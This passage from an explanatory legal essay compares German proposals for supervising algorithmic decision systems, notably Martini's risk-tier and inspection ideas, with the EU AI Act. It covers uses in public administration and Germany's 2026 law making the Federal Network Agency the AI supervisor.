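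Martini mostly proposed additions to the GDPR, including an annex listing the uses that its wider information duties would cover. The Data Ethics Commission instead called for a new EU regulation on algorithmic systems, because software can injure people or damage property without processing any personal data. The EU later adopted a separate regulation, the AI Act.

### Who influenced whom

The clearest evidence of Martini's influence comes from the consumer federation vzbv, whose *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019) describes its position as the outcome of a public debate and the two commissioned opinions. Like Martini, vzbv wanted lists of covered and exempt uses. But it wanted to extend Article 22 of the GDPR to "predominantly" automated decisions, which Martini had advised against, and to make operators of all relevant systems liable without fault, which he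 considered only for the most dangerous uses.

Martini sat on the Data Ethics Commission and could have influenced it, but his membership does not show which ideas were his. The Commission's five levels look more like Krafft and Zweig's classes than his three grades, though that resemblance does not prove much either. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe*, every expert opinion and strategy presented up to then had sought a structured assessment of risk. The GDPR and the laws on medicines and pollution had also already linked some duties to risk.

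The European Commission mentioned the German proposal for five risk levels in its white paper on AI of February 2020, but favoured a simpler division between high-risk uses and the rest.

### What the AI Act adopted

The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as harmful social scoring, and imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems. It imposes only transparency rules on some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, and few or no duties on most remaining software. A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or if its use appears on a list. The list includes hiring and creditworthiness checks, as Martini's did. The only insurance it covers is life and health, while Martini also named car liability and household insurance.

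The invented hiring program would therefore be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks throughout the program's life, check the training data and build in automatic logging, all of which is close to what Martini proposed. If the program also tried to read applicants' emotions from their faces, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the European Commission's guidelines apply to recruitment as well. The Act also addresses the problem of deleted data by letting providers process specially protected data under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

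The largest difference is who checks the program. Under the Act, the provider of hiring software assesses its own product and declares that it complies. Independent bodies mainly examine certain biometric systems and products that already need independent examination. Martini accepted self-assessment only where the foreseeable risk stayed below a critical threshold, because a provider's own grading creates legal uncertainty and some risks need close supervision. The Act follows EU product safety law, which relies heavily on manufacturers' declarations, and is much weaker on this point than the "Algorithmen-TÜV".

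A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the software only performs a narrow preparatory task. A program that merely converts applicants' CVs into a common format might qualify. Systems that profile people, such as a program that ranks applicants, cannot use this exception. The provider has to document its decision, but no authority has to confirm it in advance, whereas Martini's scheme would require such confirmation for a lower grade.

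The rules on impact assessment and public information are also narrower. Public bodies must assess how most listed high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Companies that use such systems to check creditworthiness must do the same, but ordinary private employers need not. Whoever carries out an assessment must report the result to the authority, whereas Martini wanted the main findings published on the operator's website. The Act does create a public database in which providers register most listed high-risk systems. Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors had proposed in 2018 that operators register every algorithmic decision system. Krafft and Zweig thought this unnecessary for harmless systems, such as software that selects clothing advertisements.

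The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list through delegated acts, the tool Martini had suggested. But private standards bodies write the technical standards, and providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The standards are voluntary, so this is not the transfer of legislative power that Martini considered unconstitutional, though many small firms will probably treat them as law.

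For general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, the Act uses a threshold of the kind Martini distrusted. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The figure is easy to check, but like turnover it measures size, which is only an indirect sign of danger. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

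In 2024, Martini and Christiane Wendehorst published a German commentary that explains the Act article by article. Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission.

### Objections to risk tiers

Critics raised the problem of vagueness as soon as the Data Ethics Commission reported. In the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of expert reactions, an information systems researcher in Münster asked who would set the risk levels, whether that process would be democratic, and whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data from which it learns. A professor in Paderborn supported regulation by risk but doubted that five simple levels could capture the complexity. A researcher in Hamburg warned that a general EU regulation might remain very abstract.

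These doubts are justified, because the difference between "clear" and "serious" potential for harm determines whether a supervisor gets a live interface, yet the words alone are not enough to place a given system. Krafft and Zweig concede that placement depends on one's point of view, since the Chinese government would see great public benefit in a citizen score. They propose workshops in which everyone concerned agrees on a system's position. That may work for one system at a time, but companies need to know their duties before they build a product. The AI Act's list of uses gives them a clearer answer, but it misses dangerous uses that nobody has yet added.

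AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make any list of uses harder to apply because the same agent might book a restaurant and sort job applications. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, points out that the Act has no separate term for such agents. Their classification therefore depends on the general definitions and on what people use them for.

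Others think the duties go too far. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, sees neither a legal basis nor a need for approving algorithms in general. It examines particular procedures for a particular purpose, such as the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. BaFin's objection applies less to Martini, who wanted to examine software in specific sensitive fields. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, went further and asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years.

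More than 100 civil-society groups found the Act too weak and in September 2023 called on the EU to remove the exception that lets providers decide for themselves whether a listed system is high-risk. The final Act kept the exception but did not allow it for systems that profile people. Martini's requirement of official confirmation would have addressed more of their objection, but an authority would have had to process many applications.

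### What applies in December 2026

The companies got much of the delay they wanted. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone the duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Transparency rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, began to apply in August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

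A new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on the same day. In *Verbot von KI für Nacktbilder*, Verseck (2026) argues that neither the ban nor Germany's plan to punish the perpetrators fully solves the problem, because law alone cannot abolish men's sense of entitlement.

The provider of the hiring program must already obey the AI Act's prohibitions, and employers who use it must comply with the GDPR and the AGG. But the Act will not require risk management, logging or registration for the program until December 2027. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so rejected applicants will probably have to wait until then to use it.

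## Algorithms in public administration and who should supervise them

Public authorities, which are directly bound by fundamental rights, also use software to make decisions about people. Martini wants the state to use more software. In June 2017 the Bundestag held an expert session on digitalising the state, not tied to any bill. In his written answers for the session, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch „Moderner Staat“*, Martini (2017) noted that Germany's online public services compared poorly with those of other countries.

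### Decisions without an official

In German law, an administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a building permit. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue one fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. According to Ludwigs and Velling's *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, the 2016 reform that introduced this section also made clear that authorities must still investigate the facts when they automate a procedure.

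Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess taxes by computer alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Suppose an employee files her return online and adds her commuting costs. Her employer has already reported her wages and the 5,000 euros of tax it withheld. The software compares her entries with the employer's data, calculates that her tax for the year is 4,600 euros and issues a notice with a refund of 400 euros, without any official reading the return.

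An official would review the employee's tax return if a risk filter flagged it, perhaps because her commuting costs had tripled, or if she used a special text field to explain that her case was unusual. Officials also check a random sample of returns. The Fiscal Code forbids the tax authorities to publish details of the filter if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This secrecy is sensible because people could otherwise learn how much they could claim without being noticed, but it makes part of the procedure a black box by law. The employee can still object to the tax notice.

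When a café owner applies to put ten tables on the pavement, the city has to weigh her business against the interests of pedestrians, wheelchair users and neighbours who want to sleep. Software could measure the pavement, but under section 35a, or its counterpart in state law, it could not decide the application. To automate such permits, a legislature could replace the weighing with fixed conditions, such as a minimum width left for pedestrians. The city could then issue permits faster, but it could no longer make an exception for an unusual street.

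Like Article 22 of the GDPR, section 35a covers only fully automated decisions. It does not apply if an official decides on the café's tables after reading a program's recommendation, even if the official almost always follows such recommendations.

### University places, benefits and prior approval

Martini and colleagues concluded in a 2020 study that the state may in principle use an algorithm to distribute university places. Applicants have a constitutional right to a fair share in the places at state universities, so the algorithm may not put them at an unjustified disadvantage, for example because of their sex or where they live. The legislature must choose the selection criteria rather than leave this to the universities. If no human takes part in the decisions, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions also require an express basis in German law.

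In the 2019 expert opinion, Martini goes further and suggests requiring official approval before the state uses such software. He generally thinks an approval requirement is excessive because the paperwork slows companies down, but he considers it appropriate for programs that authorities use to examine and allocate university places, social benefits or subsidies. He also mentions software that could affect elections or how public opinion forms.

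Martini does not explain separately why benefits belong on this list, but there are good reasons. His main objection to approval concerns the cost to business, which matters less when a public authority uses the program. A mistake in a central program would also affect every applicant in the country, and many of them could not wait for a court to correct it.

The AI Act treats software for university admission and essential public benefits as high-risk. However, the Act creates no "KI-TÜV" to inspect every system in advance, as Martini and Botta acknowledge in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (2024), a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

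### Police and courts

Predictive policing means using data to estimate where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them. When Martini and colleagues examined it, German police used it only for burglaries. The software worked with anonymised data about places, so data protection law generally did not apply. But some American police forces kept lists that gave residents individual risk scores. Martini and colleagues concluded that such lists would violate the German constitutional right to control one's personal data, because the intrusion would be out of proportion to the danger the police wanted to prevent.

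Predictions about places can still affect people. If the police patrol a district more often, they will probably discover more offences there, and the new data may seem to justify the patrols. This is less of a problem with burglary, which victims usually report, than with drug offences, which the police mostly find by looking for them.

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found provisions in two state police laws unconstitutional. The provisions allowed police in Hesse and Hamburg to use software that searches across separate police databases, and Hesse was already using such a program, supplied by the American company Palantir. Combining records that the police already hold can produce a new and detailed picture of a person, including someone who was only a witness or a victim. The two laws allowed this without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger, and they set few limits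 on the data and methods. A legislature can still allow automated analysis if it restricts what the software does or sets stricter conditions for more intrusive analysis.

The judgment supports the study's reasoning about proportionality, but it also applies where the police do not calculate a risk score. The Court regarded self-learning software and automated statements about how dangerous a person is as potentially more serious intrusions.

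The AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of their personality. Police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies many other systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk. The ban covers predictions about individuals, not systems that predict where burglaries are likely.

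Martini and colleagues set similar limits for criminal courts, using the example of COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A German judge could use such a program only if its result were not binding, either legally or in practice. The program would have to be transparent and could not base its result on characteristics such as origin, religion or sex. It would also have to counteract automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. That is hard because a judge who departs from a high risk score may later have to explain why a released defendant committed another crime.

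### Language models in the office

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bring the same problem into ordinary office work. Martini and Botta mention them, alongside facial recognition, as AI that authorities use for their own tasks. Under the AI Act, an authority is usually a "deployer", which uses a system that someone else provides. When the system is high-risk, the Act imposes some duties directly on the authority, not only on the provider.

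Under section 35a, a benefits office may not let a language model refuse applications by itself unless a law permits it and the office has no discretion. If the model only drafts the refusal and a caseworker checks and signs it, the section does not apply. But German authorities generally have to give reasons for written decisions, and in discretionary cases they must set out the considerations behind them. A model can write a convincing paragraph about interests that nobody weighed. The caseworker therefore has to make the decision before approving the text, and a supervisor who sees only the finished letter may not know whether this happened.

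### One authority or many

In 2019 many German authorities already supervised part of this field. The Federal Cartel Office dealt with competition, BaFin with financial firms, the state media authorities with broadcasting and online media, and the data protection authorities with personal data. Martini saw the appeal of replacing this patchwork with a single algorithm authority, which could quickly build up technical expertise, but he decided against it for three reasons.

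Supervising algorithms requires knowledge of more fields than any existing authority covers. Data protection authorities know little about anti-discrimination law, and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency lacks deep knowledge of data protection. BaFin, the financial regulator, perhaps had the most experience of checking algorithms because it supervises automated trading, but it does this to protect the trading system rather than anyone's privacy. A new authority would need all these kinds of expertise.

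The German constitution is another obstacle. The states carry out most federal laws as well as their own, and the federal government cannot take over the enforcement of state law. EU law also requires independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply transfer their work to a new body. Martini noted, however, that the federal government could centralise data protection supervision of private companies under its own commissioner. The constitutional obstacle was therefore always smaller for companies than for public authorities.

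Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors had proposed an agency for algorithmic decision systems in their 2018 report. Martini lists them among the supporters of a new authority but also credits them with suggesting something similar to his own alternative, so the two sides were not far apart. In practice, a dedicated agency with its own powers could order a company to correct a faulty credit-scoring program, while a body that only advises other authorities would have to persuade one of them to do so. That authority may have other priorities.

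### A technical unit and access to live systems

Martini instead proposed a federal support unit that would examine complex software and pass its findings to the existing authorities, which would keep their legal powers. It could also help turn legal requirements into technical standards and send specialists to assist with difficult inspections. He modelled it on the federal office for IT security (BSI) and the PTB, Germany's national institute for measurement.

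He also considered a private company owned by the state, which might find it easier to recruit good staff. The model was IQWiG, an institute that evaluates the benefits of medicines. But IQWiG mostly works with published studies, whereas software inspectors would see companies' trade secrets. Martini therefore thought a private body would need strict legal safeguards, and he preferred a public one.

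Martini wanted inspectors to see a system's source code, how it learns, which data it uses and what results it produces. Operators would also have to provide a technical interface through which the authority could test the version currently in use. This would prevent a credit agency from showing inspectors a specially prepared version while giving lenders scores from another.

Martini would not open this interface to consumer groups, because extensive tests could reveal trade secrets or make a system unstable. Drawing on Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors, he adds that a single odd result does not always prove a fault and that there were no common standards for such tests. Instead, he would let authorised consumer groups compel the authority to run a test if they presented indications of unlawful conduct and showed that they could not otherwise make proper use of their right to sue.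 He compares this to the procedure by which a crime victim can ask a court to order a prosecution.

Giving consumer groups the right to demand a test of a system is a good compromise if the courts do not ask for too much evidence at the start. A consumer group can collect complaints from many people, which an individual cannot easily do, but it still has no access to the system. If it needed statistical proof of discrimination before it could demand a test, the right would be of little use.

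Martini also wanted larger operators of sensitive systems to appoint a risk manager with knowledge of statistics and computing. The risk manager would look for errors and press the company to correct them, much as an actuary does at an insurer, and might be personally liable. Smaller operators and those with less sensitive systems could appoint one voluntarily and receive lighter supervision in return.

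The AI Act adopts part of this approach. Supervisors can demand access to data and documents, but providers need not maintain a permanent live interface. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test if the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has violated those rights. Consumer groups can complain to the supervisor but have no comparable right to request a test.

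### Martini's turn to the Federal Network Agency

By May 2024 Martini was recommending something much closer to a single authority. He and Botta advised Germany to have one federal body supervise companies' AI, preferably the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways.

The AI Act had changed the question of who should supervise algorithms because it follows product safety law, which up to 80 German authorities apply, sometimes in different ways. Each country must also take a single position on the European board that coordinates the Act. The constitutional obstacle was manageable for the supervision of companies, because the federal government has power over economic law and may entrust its enforcement to a federal authority. Martini and Botta advised against creating a new authority because it would spend its first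 years finding staff and organising itself.

Martini and Botta compared four existing authorities. They read the AI Act as requiring complete independence from ministerial instructions, which ruled out the Federal Cartel Office and the BSI. They conceded that a less strict reading was possible, but warned that Germany would risk being sued by the European Commission if it relied on one. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection was already independent, but state commissioners supervise most private companies' use of data, so a company would still have had to deal with two authorities. They also saw a possible conflict between defending data protection and promoting innovation, which is also a task of supervisors under the AI Act.

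The Federal Network Agency had experience with product safety from supervising radio equipment, and EU law on online platforms already required part of it to be fully independent. But the choice was closer than the recommendation suggests. In the report's comparison, the agency was only partly independent and the commissioner lacked experience with product safety, and the legislature could have fixed either weakness.

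Martini's earlier concern about expertise also remains, because staff who know about radio interference now have to judge whether hiring software discriminates against women. Martini and Botta proposed borrowing employees from the Anti-Discrimination Agency and linking the authorities in a network, an idea the Data Ethics Commission had already put forward. This keeps part of the 2019 model, but the central body now has its own enforcement powers.

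Supervision of public authorities' use of AI is harder to centralise. Each state supervises its own administration, and Martini and Botta argue that a federal body could take this over only through a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federal government and the states. Even a treaty would have limits, because the constitution generally forbids a third level of administration between the federal and state levels. The conference of state digital ministers (DMK) cited their report for this view in a resolution and noted that the legal scholar David Roth-Isigkeit disagreed.

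### The implementing law of 2026

The government bill acknowledged that EU countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a deadline Germany missed. In October 2025 the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* welcomed the plan to use an existing independent federal authority. On 23 March, Botta (2026) submitted a statement on the bill to the Bundestag that built on his report with Martini and criticised Germany for still not meeting its obligations.

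The states objected to the division of work. On 27 March the Bundesrat (2026), which represents them at federal level, complained that the bill created duplicate structures and asked the federal government to take over AI supervision for products that other authorities already monitor. Martini had seen the states' powers as an obstacle to central supervision, but here the states wanted more of it, partly because of cost. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the expense of new laws, had estimated that the February draft would cost the federal government 15.9 million euros a year and the states 33.1 million.

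The Bundesrat nevertheless approved the law in July. Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed and that the Federal Network Agency became the central supervisory and coordinating authority. The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline. As of December 2026, Germany therefore has a supervisor before the postponed duties for most high-risk systems apply.

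The agency also gets a coordination and competence centre, the closest counterpart to Martini's support unit. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed it mainly as a clear point of contact for start-ups and smaller firms. Martini designed his unit to help inspectors, so the centre's usefulness for supervision will depend on how many technical specialists it can spare for that work.

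The bill provided for an independent chamber inside the agency to supervise especially sensitive systems, including those used by police, border authorities and courts. IEP's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026), published shortly before the law passed, explains that the chamber would not supervise AI developed or used by the states' own authorities. That is a large exception, because the states run most of Germany's police forces and courts. In Hesse, a Green bill (Hessischer Landtag, 2025) proposed giving the task to the state's data protection commissioner, whose office had rejected OQ's complaint about her SCHUFA score.
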